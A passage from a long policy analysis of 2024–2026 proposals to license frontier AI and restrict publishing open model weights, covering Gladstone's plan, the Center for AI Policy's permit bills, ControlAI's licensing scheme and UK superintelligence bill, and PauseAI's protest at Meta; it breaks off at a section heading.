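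The example was also much stricter than federal policy at the time. It would have outlawed training a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which was below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold for reporting in President Biden's executive order.

Mowshowitz did not think that leaking or publishing GPT-3.5, which falls in Tier 3, would be a big deal. He wanted the duty to protect weights to start no lower than 10²⁵ FLOP and expected that in practice it would have to start at 10²⁶. He thought the lowest realistic threshold for banning training outright was 10²⁷, a hundred times Gladstone's example, and that 10²⁸ was more likely. He predicted that Gladstone's thresholds would gravely harm American competitiveness and push AI development abroad, mostly to Britain and other friendly countries. He expected his own to do little harm, except to future models that might really be dangerous.

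Edouard Harris replied that all the thresholds were "solely examples and not actual recommendations". They showed how to calculate a consistent set of limits, and the report left the real limits to the regulator because any fixed number might soon be out of date. He said the correction also answered most of the criticism from Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, a company that publishes open models. Brooks was one of the few early critics who had read the full report.

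The executive summary supports Harris. It calls the scheme an "example regulatory regime" and says regulators are expected to set and update their own thresholds. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but replied that people will treat printed numbers as a proposal despite any disclaimers, so authors should choose examples they would adopt.

Harris is right about what Gladstone recommended, but his correction leaves the plan without the numbers that determine whom the law affects. A publication limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have stopped most serious open-weight development, while a limit of 10²⁷ would have stopped none at the time, so people who supported the structure in 2024 could not have known which outcome they were supporting.

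There is a reasonable case for starting with a low threshold. A fixed threshold lets through stronger models every year, and governments may find it politically hard to lower it once companies have built products under it. FAISA would have had the power to lower its limits, but doing so could not recall weights that had already been published. A low limit also gives researchers a strong reason to find methods that need less compute, and the more they succeed, the less a model's compute indicates its danger. Gladstone warned, Time reports, that if algorithms improve far enough, controlling computing power could become an impractical way to contain advanced AI.

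### Criticism of the evidence and the politics

Gladstone's most striking material came from its interviews. In a thread announcing the report, quoted by Mowshowitz, Edouard Harris recounted a running joke inside one laboratory that its poor security did more for America's adversaries than their own efforts did. Mowshowitz, who already shared most of Gladstone's fears, believed the account but did not think it should convince a sceptic. He counted three worried insiders, out of roughly 200 people interviewed, in the passage on whether laboratories could keep control of their systems. A sceptic could assume that these were the three most worried, so he wanted to know what share of all the interviewees thought their laboratory unprepared.

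Gladstone asked frontier AI researchers for the chance that AI would lead to "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Krietzberg, in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, reports that Edouard Harris later said five to ten people had responded, which is far too few to represent the field. Harris also called the 20% somewhat anomalous, though he added that people working on the most advanced systems gave higher numbers. The question is also vague. As Mowshowitz pointed out, the winner of an election might have global and irreversible effects.

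Krietzberg found a more basic weakness in the argument that people could lose control of AI. Gladstone acknowledged that there was no direct empirical evidence on whether a future artificial general intelligence, a system able to match or outperform people at most tasks, would behave dangerously or safely. It relied on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. Krietzberg also cited Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, who had argued the year before that the harms AI already causes should come first.

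This criticism weakens the proposed ceiling on training more than the restriction on publishing weights. Gladstone justified its Tier 4 by the risk of losing control, which rests on theory. The restriction on publication rests partly on facts that anyone could check in 2024, namely that weights cannot be recalled and that safeguards are cheap to remove. But it also depends on the claim that a model at the chosen threshold would give attackers something important. Gladstone's evidence for that claim was thin, and Mowshowitz reckoned that GPT-3.5 gave attackers very little.

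David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that the report contained a lot of hype but also identified real threats and good directions for policy. He particularly liked the proposals to secure the supply chain. He doubted that artificial general intelligence was near or that any law could bring AI back under control. He expected AI regulations to be among the hardest to create, especially across borders. When asked why the world should not simply shut AI down, he answered that every basic technology can do both good and harm.

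Mowshowitz thought Gladstone had left out the best arguments against its plan. One was that governments often regulate badly, and the law that passes may look little like the one its supporters drafted. The other was that large companies can learn to use a licensing system against smaller rivals, even if they opposed it at first. He still preferred licensing to doing nothing. The second objection is particularly serious for open weights, because a company that sells access to a closed model profits directly when an agency refuses to let someone else give a similar one away.

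Others welcomed the report. According to Krietzberg, ControlAI was heartened that people at the highest levels were taking the danger seriously. Ed Newton-Rex, who runs the non-profit Fairly Trained, called the report "extremely important" for urging the government to act fast.

Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Time that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the recommended ceiling on training, barring some outside shock. The ceiling would have replaced a policy of reporting and extra requirements with a prohibition. Mowshowitz replied that Allen would probably have said the same about a reporting threshold a year or two earlier, and the government had since adopted one.

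Allen was more sympathetic to the proposal on weights. He accepted that open models make the risks harder for policymakers to manage, but asked whether a ban would just move the open-source community to Europe. Gladstone's fifth line of effort was meant to address this by spreading the same rules through international law. Mowshowitz could not see why China would agree to a system in which America and its allies also controlled the supply of chips. His objection matters more now, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. In 2024, the obvious target was an American company, and The Decoder pointed out that a ban would affect Meta, which was expected to publish a model at GPT-4's level.

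### What the authors did next

Beall left Gladstone and, on the day the report came out, launched a political action committee called Americans for AI Safety. It aimed to raise millions of dollars and get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024. The Harris brothers kept briefing policymakers. In April the Center for AI Policy released its own bill, which would also have required permits.

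In June 2024, Gladstone published a guide for Congress based on the plan. In it, Gladstone asked for tiered licences for AI developers, hardware makers and data-centre companies; liability for accidents, recklessness and deliberate misuse; and protection for whistleblowers. Developers would have to show with high confidence that a model was safe before developing it, which reverses the usual order of training first and testing afterwards. The announcement by Gladstone AI (2024) does not mention outlawing the publication of weights. The omission may have been tactical, since Gladstone had expected the idea to be unpopular. An agency with power to license developers could still impose the restriction as a condition, so Gladstone could leave it out without abandoning it.

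The government instead moved toward supporting open weights. In July 2024, NTIA concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to justify restricting them, though it wanted officials to keep monitoring them and be ready to act. A year later, the Trump administration adopted a plan that supports the use of open-source AI, according to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

Edouard Harris nevertheless thought officials had become far more receptive to the underlying fear. In 2025 he recalled that Gladstone had met heavy resistance behind the scenes to using words such as "extinction" and even "AGI" in the report, which was mostly written in 2023. He wrote that he would have been lucky then to find one official among many sceptics who took the idea seriously, but that by 2025 entire offices did.

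## The Center for AI Policy's permit bills of 2024 and 2025

The Center for AI Policy had a complete bill ready on the day Gladstone published its plan. In *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a web page dated 11 March, the Center said that its bill corresponded to Gladstone's fourth line of effort, on permanent legislation, but that it did not necessarily agree with every suggestion in the report. Both plans would create an agency called FAISA. The Center formally announced the bill on 9 April. The page it posted that day, *Model Legislation* (2024), has almost the same wording but does not mention Gladstone.

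The Center was less than a year old. Thomas Larsen, Jason Green-Lowe and Jakub Kraus led it, with help from volunteers and money from Lightspeed Grants and private donors. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* argued that governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years. Officials would first have to secure computing resources, understand the risks and be prepared to shut projects down, and the Center wanted its legislation to build that capacity. This explains why so much of the bill is about tracking chips and hiring experts.

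In the Center's announcement, *Release* (2024), Green-Lowe, by then executive director, made the more familiar argument that private companies lack the right incentives to deal fully with the danger. He added that the leading developers had admitted this.

### Four tiers of concern

In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section, and the section numbers below are his. Section 3 sorts models by how dangerous they might be and uses training compute as a provisional guide.

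| Tier | Which models | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | no abilities likely to pose major security risks; at first, any model below 10²⁴ FLOP | nothing |
| Medium concern | a small chance of acquiring such an ability; at first, 10²⁴ FLOP or more | register the training plan and test monthly |
| High concern | at least one ability that could pose major security risks, or abilities at or very near the frontier | obtain permits |
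| Extremely high concern | the agency would define these within 12 months | meet requirements that the agency would write within 30 months |

Gladstone's example would have required developers to protect their weights at 10²⁴ FLOP. The Center's bill would only have required them to register and test at that threshold, but Mowshowitz still thought it was too low.

The bill counts the compute of the "final training run". A developer that trained a model in two long rounds could therefore argue that only the second round counted. The agency could close this loophole by updating the technical definitions, which sections 5 and 6 allow it to do.

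A model could also count as high-concern for being close to the best in the world, even if nobody had found a dangerous ability in it. The bill's reasoning is that such models pose threats nobody fully understands yet.

For the top tier, section 9 requires the agency to consider whether developers have mathematical proof that a system is robustly aligned (reliably does what it should). The agency would also consider whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction or to copy itself without human help. Mowshowitz doubted that any system powerful enough for this tier could pass. If he is right, the tier would in practice be a prohibition until safety research improved, though the bill leaves the tier's threshold blank.

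### One developer's path to publication

Suppose a company called Alder wants to train a general-purpose model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and then publish the weights. Training will take about 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the model starts in the medium-concern category.

Under section 7, Alder must register its plan before training. The plan states who will train the model and where, the most compute training will use, the model's purpose and its scores on benchmarks the agency has chosen. Mowshowitz found it odd to ask for scores before training had begun. Alder must then test the model every month. If the model reaches 80% on any of certain listed benchmarks, it becomes high-concern, and Alder must report this and stop training.

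Suppose this happens in the third month. Alder now needs permits, which section 8 divides into four kinds. A hardware permit covers one collection of chips, a training permit one system, a weights permit one set of weights, and a deployment permit one final version of a model for a specific set of users. If Alder substantially changes any of these, it has to apply again.

Developers of some systems, such as self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators, could use a fast-track form of less than two pages (section 8d). Alder's general-purpose model does not fit any of these examples. Mowshowitz worried that eligibility depended too much on the developer's stated purpose for a system. He would have based it on what the system could do, because a model trained for a narrow purpose may pick up broader abilities.

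To resume training, Alder has to set out the model's maximum intended capabilities, explain why they are safe and offer a theory of how they will develop (section 8i). It also needs a compute budget, a schedule, protection against the model escaping during training, and a plan for halting if the results depart from its predictions. The agency would score the application partly on the applicant's "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities" (section 8f). Alder has just been surprised by its own model, so it could lose points on this factor even before the question of publication comes up.

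Three randomly chosen officials, called AI Judges in the bill, would decide the application within 60 days with help from private technical evaluators (section 10). They could approve it, refuse it, ask for revisions or attach conditions. Section 8e would let the agency require outside audits, limits on compute, watermarks and insurance.

Suppose Alder gets its hardware and training permits and finishes the model. It still needs a permit to hold the weights. The criteria in section 8h include knowing customers' real identities, preventing theft and limiting access to people with proper permits. Alder can meet these while the weights stay on its own servers, but it can't meet the last one if it posts them online, because most people who download them will have no permit.

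Section 15c would make it a misdemeanour to use or improve a frontier model without a permit. Read literally, the bill would require everyone who downloads and uses Alder's published model to get a permit too, unless the agency made some general arrangement for them.

Alder then applies to deploy the model to the whole world. Section 8j asks for:

- evidence that the model is robustly aligned under plausible conditions
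- a plan for tracing its use
- a plan for preventing use in places without adequate AI safety laws
- a plan for keeping later changes, such as fine-tuning, from making it more dangerous
- a plan for monitoring it and shutting it down if necessary.

The judges would also consider whether the model could speed up AI research, survive or spread on its own, or help cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz counted eight considerations and concluded that an open-weight model fails five of them, because its developer doesn't control the copies or what downloaders do to them.

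Section 8k nevertheless requires the judges to consider fairly both the risks of open-source frontier systems, such as the difficulty of removing a dangerous model from the market, and their benefits, such as collaborative and transparent development. It also forbids automatic decisions, and section 8d exempts open-source applicants from fees. Mowshowitz thought this made little sense because he could not see how a model could be high-concern under these criteria and still be safe to publish, though he allowed that a developer might share its code or training data.

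He is probably right about a model with a proven dangerous ability. But Alder's model is high-concern only because of a benchmark score. If further tests found nothing dangerous, judges who took section 8k seriously could decide that the benefits made up for the lack of control. The bill does not fix how many points each criterion is worth, so the agency's scoring rules would settle whether such a model had a real chance. Depending on its views, the agency could ban open weights at the frontier without any further law or allow many releases.

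If the judges refuse, Alder can go to a permanent appeal board, which may consider the case afresh, and then to the courts (section 11). Mowshowitz objected to these extra chances. Criminal courts give them to defendants because convicting an innocent person is the worse error, he argued, but here the worse error is to release a dangerous model. The objection is especially serious for open weights, since the agency cannot correct a mistaken approval. But without an appeal, Alder would have no remedy if three randomly chosen officials misjudged a harmless model.

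### Offences, liability and emergency powers

If Alder goes ahead after a refusal, or knowingly breaks a condition of its permit, it commits a felony under section 15b. Making false statements in an application or ignoring an emergency order is also a felony. The penalty is 10 to 25 years in prison. Mowshowitz thought this acceptable because prosecutors would generally have to prove that people knew what they were doing.

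Going ahead without applying for a permit is only a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year in jail plus fines, while going ahead after a refusal is a felony. A developer determined to publish could therefore avoid the felony by never applying. Mowshowitz disliked this incentive, and it is a serious flaw where publication is concerned, because a single upload is enough to release the weights.

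Deliberately lowering a benchmark score to avoid scrutiny is also a misdemeanour. Mowshowitz thought it should be a felony, since it amounts to lying on an application. Gladstone's example regime was also vulnerable to developers failing its test on purpose.

A permit would not protect Alder from lawsuits. Section 14 combines a duty of care with strict liability, subject to an exception for honest error, and allows punitive damages. Liability is joint and several, so a victim can collect the full amount from any one responsible party. If a criminal modified Alder's model and caused a disaster, the victims could sue Alder for the full damages. Alder could not defend itself by arguing that the model was open-source or that nobody could have foreseen its misalignment. Mowshowitz supported liability in principle but suspected that these terms went too far.

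Section 16 would let the president declare an emergency for up to a year over an AI-related threat to national security. The government could then suspend permits, seize model weights, limit access to hardware or halt frontier AI work generally. Only Congress could extend the emergency. These powers could stop a release planned for the following day if officials knew about it. Mowshowitz disliked emergency powers but saw no alternative. He thought that a president who believed an AI system was about to cause a disaster would act even without a law, and that it was better to have one.

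### How much power for the agency

Most of the criticism concerned the agency. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read in his career. He pointed to section 6, which he thought was designed to get around Congress and the courts.

If Congress disapproves a federal agency's rule, the agency may not issue another that is substantially the same. The Center's bill would treat a new rule as different if it changed one important threshold or consequence by at least 20%. If Congress rejected a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, the agency could issue a new rule with a threshold of 1.2 × 10²⁴. Mowshowitz agreed with Chilson that this provision was a trick and wanted it removed.

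Mowshowitz was more tolerant of the rest of the section. The agency could skip the usual waiting period for a rule if delay would create a major security risk, but Congress could still overturn the rule. Courts could not weaken a stricter definition without clear and convincing evidence that doing so was safe, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. He was uneasy about this limit on judges, but thought Congress could never keep up with AI if it had to make every detailed decision itself.

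He had his own doubts about the scoring system. It would count an applicant's reputation and resources, so a company could follow every written rule and still be refused a permit. He could imagine officials refusing Elon Musk or shutting out newcomers. But he didn't think fixed rules would solve the problem, because a company could satisfy their wording while defeating their purpose, and rules strict enough to prevent that would burden everyone else.

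The agency's discretion also means a developer might spend a fortune on chips and training without knowing what score it needed to deploy the result. The bill required support for small businesses and exempted some applicants from fees, but left the size of the fee to the agency. Mowshowitz wrote that any fee large enough to matter would be outrageous. For an open-source developer, the fee matters much less than the uncertainty, because few would pay for a large training run if they might never get permission to publish.

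Jules Robins, who answered Mowshowitz's call for other people to read the bill, had nearly the opposite worry. Robins would have been thrilled to see something like it pass, but thought it relied heavily on top officials believing in its purpose. Robins also worried that officials might miss some of the relevant training if developers learned to train frontier models on scattered computers instead of one large stock of specialised chips. Mowshowitz expected that method to remain inefficient for some time.

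Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a requirement to get official permission before speaking or publishing, and American courts rarely allow one. Mowshowitz replied that critics like Duffield warn against every bill, so one can learn little about any particular bill from their warnings. That may be fair to the critics, but it doesn't address whether the bill is constitutional.

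*Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of how courts might treat limits on AI models and research, gives the problem more weight. It lists the First Amendment, which protects speech, among the main legal risks, along with administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment, but concludes that effective regulation is possible if lawmakers prepare for these challenges. The Center's permits for weights and deployment look more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than its hardware permit, because publishing a file resembles speech far more than assembling chips does.

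The drafters apparently expected constitutional challenges. In Section 21, they ask judges who find part of the law unconstitutional to amend that part so that it reduces major security risks as far as the Constitution permits. Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, exaggerated when he read this as a claim that AI is too frightening for the Constitution to apply, since the clause keeps to constitutional limits. Mowshowitz liked the idea of letting judges revise a law in line with its purpose, but acknowledged that the American system does not normally allow it.

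Jeremiah Johnson dismissed the bill as incompetent. Mowshowitz gave it, without comment, to someone experienced in politics outside AI, who found it professionally drafted and called it "a very good v1". The reader mainly objected to creating a new agency, which would take longer than an existing one to hire staff and start enforcing rules.

Mowshowitz expected advocates of open weights to oppose any such bill, because they want people to be free to do as they like with a model and such bills exist to limit that freedom. He challenged them to propose another way to achieve the bill's aims and said nobody had offered him even the start of a plan. His challenge assumes that the danger is real. Someone who thinks a particular model adds little risk has no reason to accept a permit requirement for it, whether or not a better safeguard exists.

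### What changed in 2025

On 29 April 2025 the Center released a second version, the Responsible AI Act. Green-Lowe described it as friendlier to Republicans, with more work for private auditors and less for government officials.

The plan announced by the Center for AI Policy (2025) centres on independent audits. Before deploying a frontier model, a developer would need auditors to certify that it had adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit and could demand further safeguards before granting a permit.

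Green-Lowe explained the reasoning in an appeal for funds the following month. Some developers already invite outside evaluators to test their models but can limit their access, often giving them a preview version and too little time. If the law required an audit and the government could block a model that did poorly, evaluators could more easily insist on proper access and report everything that worried them. The arrangement still depends on a capable government office, because auditors who rely on developers for business may hesitate to fail them.

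The bill also applied to far fewer developers, because it exempted makers of narrow AI and developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour to rent and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the first bill required registration would cost about $1.4 million, while $1 billion would buy about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

On the same assumptions, training Meta's Llama 3.1 would cost roughly $53 million, far below the limit. But the announcement refers to developers who spend less than $1 billion, which could mean spending on one model or on all of a company's training. If it means all training, a large company could need a permit even for a fairly cheap open-weight model.

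The new version kept a lighter form of hardware tracking. The largest data centres would have to meet minimum security standards and identify their customers. Wholesalers would have to report when they sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter. Green-Lowe wanted the government to be able to pause AI development, though the Center was not asking for a pause, and he pointed out that the government did not even have a list of the country's data centres.

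The later bill also kept the emergency powers and added compensation for innocent parties. Green-Lowe meant the powers for crises that unfold over days or weeks. He argued that without a plan the government might hesitate too long or overreact, for example by nationalising all advanced AI in response to a minor threat.

On liability, he says the federal government could sue on the public's behalf over major security risks. Private groups could sue only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage. Developers, makers of add-on software and users could all be jointly liable for a catastrophe, so a developer could not escape liability by leaving the risky work to a partner with no money.

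Neither the announcement nor Green-Lowe's summary mentions a special rule for open-weight models. If publishing weights counted as deployment, a developer above the spending limit would have needed an auditor to certify safeguards that downloaders could remove. Few careful auditors would do that for a model with dangerous abilities. But if the limit applied to each model separately, most developers of open-weight models would have been exempt. The second bill could therefore have been nearly as strict as the first for the most expensive open releases while exempting the rest.

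Green-Lowe also defended the bill against people who wanted stricter measures. When he raised a ban or pause on superintelligence with congressional staff, he got "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended, but staff invited him back when he talked about mandatory audits. He thought voluntary standards would fail because a single company could ignore them, and he cited OpenAI's broken promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research. State laws were vulnerable because the federal government could override them.

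He replied to the objection that regulation would help China by saying that better security at American data centres would slow the transfer of technology, and that China was not close enough for three more weeks of testing to erase America's lead. This reply works better for closed models than for open ones, because an American permit requirement does not stop a Chinese company from publishing its own weights.

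### No sponsor, and no money

In *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center called the second bill roughly the minimum needed to give humanity a reasonable chance of survival. It also told congressional offices that they could use any part of the bill without crediting the Center.

No member of Congress appears to have introduced either version. Green-Lowe's May 2025 appeal to possible donors is good evidence for this, at least up to then, because he listed the Center's successes and would almost certainly have mentioned a sponsor. He reported 406 congressional meetings and about a dozen endorsements of other people's bills. He said three offices had accepted the Center's edits to their own draft legislation, such as one giving a safety office more power, but none of those bills passed. He did not name the offices, so outsiders cannot check how much the edits mattered.

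He had not expected quick success. The Center wanted a plan ready for the moment when a disaster or a mass movement made Congress willing to act. He thought safety advocates had wasted such a moment in spring 2023, when warnings from prominent AI figures alarmed Congress but the advocates had no bill to offer.

The Center ran out of money first. It needed about $1.6 million a year for a staff of ten, and in May 2025 it had about $150,000 left. Donors who had given six-figure sums after a half-hour call in 2024 had lost interest. Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy, two large funders of AI safety work, gave nothing that year, and neither did MIRI or Scott Alexander. Green-Lowe said that none of them had offered specific criticism. Some told him that other projects looked more promising, or that politics no longer seemed an effective route to AI safety.

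In June 2025, Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Center for AI Policy had shut down for lack of funding. The Center says it stopped most active operations that month and laid off most of its staff. It kept a small reserve to review important federal bills confidentially and support a network of volunteers. To restart, it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

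## ControlAI and PauseAI: licences and prohibitions proposed by campaign groups

The Center for AI Policy wrote its bills for a time when Congress would be ready to act. ControlAI and PauseAI have tried to get legislators ready sooner, ControlAI mainly by briefing them and PauseAI by protesting. Both want to stop companies from building superintelligence. Publishing weights is a side issue in most of their proposals, although protesters did once demonstrate specifically about it outside a Meta office.

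### *A Narrow Path*

In October 2024, ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to keep anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. In the first phase, countries would immediately pass laws against developing AI that nobody can control. In the second, they would set up international institutions strong enough to withstand secret projects and rivalry between states. In the third, scientists would have time to work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

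The first phase has four conditions, none of which mentions publication. No AI may improve other AIs, be capable of breaking out of the environment it runs in, be "unbounded", or reach a superhuman level at general tasks. An AI is unbounded if it lacks a safety case, meaning a robust argument that it will not use its dangerous capabilities.

Countries would enforce the conditions partly through licences. The table is based on ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief written for lawmakers in any country.

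| Licence | Who needs it | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Training | developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | detailed plans for reducing risk, including how to shut down a system that proves too dangerous |
| Compute | cloud companies and data centres above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | tracking hardware and identifying customers |
| Application | developers who build on a licensed model | keeping modifications within the safety rules; approval is automatic if capabilities do not rise significantly |

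The compute licence makes the training licence harder to evade. An unlicensed data centre running just below 10¹⁷ operations a second would need 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the training threshold. About 250 H100 chips, at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, are enough to reach 10¹⁷, so the licence would apply even to fairly small operators. Ten unlicensed centres could still reach the training threshold in under four months if someone found an efficient way to link them.

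The regulator would also ban the capabilities named in the four conditions, even in models too small to need a licence. If a developer broke these bans, the regulator could withdraw its licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges.

ControlAI adapted the scheme for the Trump administration in March 2025. Its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) proposed making the government's AI Safety Institute an independent agency, run by commissioners from both parties and possibly funded by fees from the companies it regulates. Developers building on a licensed model would have to declare its purpose and sector, to keep companies from getting a dangerous general-purpose model approved for one narrow use and then selling it for others.

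### What a licence holder could do with the weights

Neither ControlAI's brief nor its American submission mentions weights or open release. ControlAI does not propose making it an offence to publish a model, or promise that a licensed developer may publish one. Readers have to infer any restriction on publication from the other duties.

The most obvious obstacle to publishing weights is the duty to plan for a shutdown. ControlAI's proposed AI Safety Board could order a shutdown, but a developer could not carry it out on published copies. A regulator could therefore refuse to license any model whose developer meant to publish it. A more lenient regulator might accept a shutdown plan that covered only the training run and the developer's own servers.

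The safety case would also have to hold for copies whose safeguards someone had removed. A developer could make that case for a model that never had dangerous abilities, but for a model that can hack well, it would have to show that nobody who downloaded the model could get it to hack, and nobody knows how to do that.

Anyone who built a product on the published model would also need an application licence. The publisher could not check that they had one, because it would not know who had downloaded the file, so the regulator would have to find these developers itself.

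Together, these duties would probably stop the publication of dangerous models above 10²⁵ FLOP. A harmless model above that threshold might be allowed, depending on how the regulator interpreted the shutdown duty. Below the threshold, developers could publish freely unless their models had a banned capability.

The wording of those bans matters for open weights. Under the general brief, an AI system must not "be able to" escape its environment, whereas under the American version it must not escape. A developer breaks the first rule by building a model that can escape, but might break the second only when a copy does, perhaps one running on a stranger's computer. ControlAI probably meant to forbid the capability in both cases, because it told the White House that the rule would ensure that models posed no cybersecurity threat.

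### The Direct Institutional Plan and the 2026 bill

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, from 2025, starts from what one country can do now, whereas *A Narrow Path* started from what the whole world would have to do. Campaigners first design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. They then inform everyone with a part in the democratic process, from lawmakers to journalists, and persuade them to take a position. Anyone can join in without ControlAI's permission. ControlAI hopes that once enough countries have acted at home, they will agree on a treaty, which is where MIRI's draft begins.

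The policies changed little at first. ControlAI still wanted licences for advanced AI, a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, and a duty to show, before running an AI, that it would not use forbidden capabilities.

ControlAI made the larger change in its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a British bill published in September 2026. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with helping to write the legislation. The bill includes no licence in either its bans or its rules on the steps leading to superintelligence, so a developer who wanted to build superintelligence safely could not apply to anyone for permission.

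The bill defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can overpower, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition has no compute threshold. It would be a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to develop such a system intentionally or recklessly, or to intentionally deploy or operate one.

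A developer cannot easily tell in advance whether a planned model will meet that definition, so the bill also regulates what it calls precursors. Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who their customers are and how much they use. Developers would have to take precautions, such as filtering training data, to avoid materially improving four skills when an AI exercises them without meaningful human direction:

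- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into harmful acts
- acquiring money and other financial resources
- developing dangerous technology, including biological weapons.

The bill would make automating AI research a crime in itself. It applies where AI systems do a substantial part of the research and shape its aims or methods without a person approving each important stage. An engineer who has a model write code to her own specification should be safe. The bill is narrower than ControlAI's 2025 statement that AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems. Taken literally, that would forbid much ordinary engineering, because developers routinely use models to write code and produce training data.

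The bans do not mention publishing weights, but section 17, on penalties, requires the court to order the forfeiture of the weights and all copies after a conviction for developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. The court must then order their destruction unless investigators need them. The order would have little effect on weights that were already public.

Publication could still fall under section 7, which makes it a crime to recklessly facilitate the development of superintelligence. Prosecutors could argue that posting a strong model helped others build a stronger one. They would have to show that there was a substantial risk and that a reasonable person with the same knowledge would not have gone ahead. Section 8 presumes a substantial risk if the person's activities are connected with a material improvement in one of the four skills. The case would be plausible against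 the first publisher of a model far better at hacking than anything else available, but weak against someone who posted a model similar to existing ones.

The bill might have more effect on people who modify published models. Section 13 counts an improvement as material if an expert would see a meaningful increase in "the AI system's capacity" at the skill, which appears to compare a system with its own earlier version, not with the best models in the world. For example, a security company might fine-tune a small open-weight model to break into clients' networks autonomously, with their consent, to test their defences. The company may have materially improved a forbidden skill even if the model is still much weaker than those anyone can download. The government would have to keep the burden of its precautions proportionate to the risk, which might spare such a company. But section 7 treats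 work designed to materially improve one of these skills as facilitating superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence to the deliberate offence. The drafters could fix this with an exception for improvements that leave a model well behind those already available.

### What British legislators signed

ControlAI's first campaign under the plan was in Britain. In less than three months, more than 20 parliamentarians publicly supported it, over a third of those ControlAI had briefed. The number had passed 100 by December 2025, according to The Epoch Times' *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*. In 2026 a legislator promoting a bill on superintelligence put it at more than 125 in an article for PoliticsHome. The supporters named in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* include members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures as well as Westminster.

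The statement they support notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It contrasts specialised AI, which helps science, medicine and growth, with superintelligent AI, which "would compromise national and global security". It ends with a call for Britain to deliver on its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

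The statement does not mention a prohibition, a licence or open weights, so a legislator who favours nothing stronger than compulsory safety tests could sign it. The number of signatures is good evidence that many legislators take the danger seriously and want a law of some kind, but not that they would vote to stop anyone publishing a model.

Far fewer have endorsed specific measures. More than ten MPs backed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill in 2026 that would let a minister order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the power as a last resort. It could stop copies of an open-weight model running in British data centres, but not those running abroad or on people's own machines.

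Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who had worked with ControlAI on the amendment, introduced the group's superintelligence bill in the Commons on 8 September 2026. He told MPs that no company, government or individual knew how to keep a superintelligent AI under control. The bill has little chance of passing. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support this one but was exploring narrower measures against threats to national security.

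ControlAI now works in other countries too. In 2025, the number of lawmakers it had briefed in Canada and Germany rose from about 50 to more than 100 within two months, with one employee in each country, according to its own report on the year. In the United States, it counts over 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff. Its page about the American campaign says it has also helped people send more than 195,000 messages calling for a law against developing superintelligence. This demand goes much further than the British statement but does not include a ban on publishing weights. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have since proposed a law against developing superintelligence.

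### PauseAI and the protest at Meta

The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023. The group wants governments to halt the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It proposes a treaty and an international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The new agency would have to approve large training runs and the deployment of the resulting models.

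During a pause, developers would have no new, stronger models to publish. The proposal would affect existing models only through the agency's power over deployment. If posting weights counts as deployment, a company would need approval before posting the weights of a model it had already trained.

On 29 September 2023, protesters outside Meta's office in San Francisco demanded that the company stop publishing model weights. Holly Elmore, who later led PauseAI's American organisation, organised the protest against what she called the "irreversible proliferation" of AI models. Meta had released Llama 2 that July for almost anyone to download and use commercially. It had meant to limit its previous model, LLaMA, to approved researchers, but someone leaked the weights within about two weeks of its release.

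Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had defended the release of Llama 2 partly on safety grounds, arguing that more people can examine open software and fix problems. This is a good argument about accidental flaws, because honest users want the corrected version. It does not address the protesters' worry about misuse, since someone who wants a dangerous model can keep the old one.

The protest did not change Meta's policy. In July 2024 the company published Llama 3.1. Its largest version used more training compute than outside estimates give for GPT-4, which PauseAI had chosen as its limit. A year later Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. This was somewhat closer to the protesters' position, but nothing suggests that they were the reason for the change.

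### Objections to the two programmes

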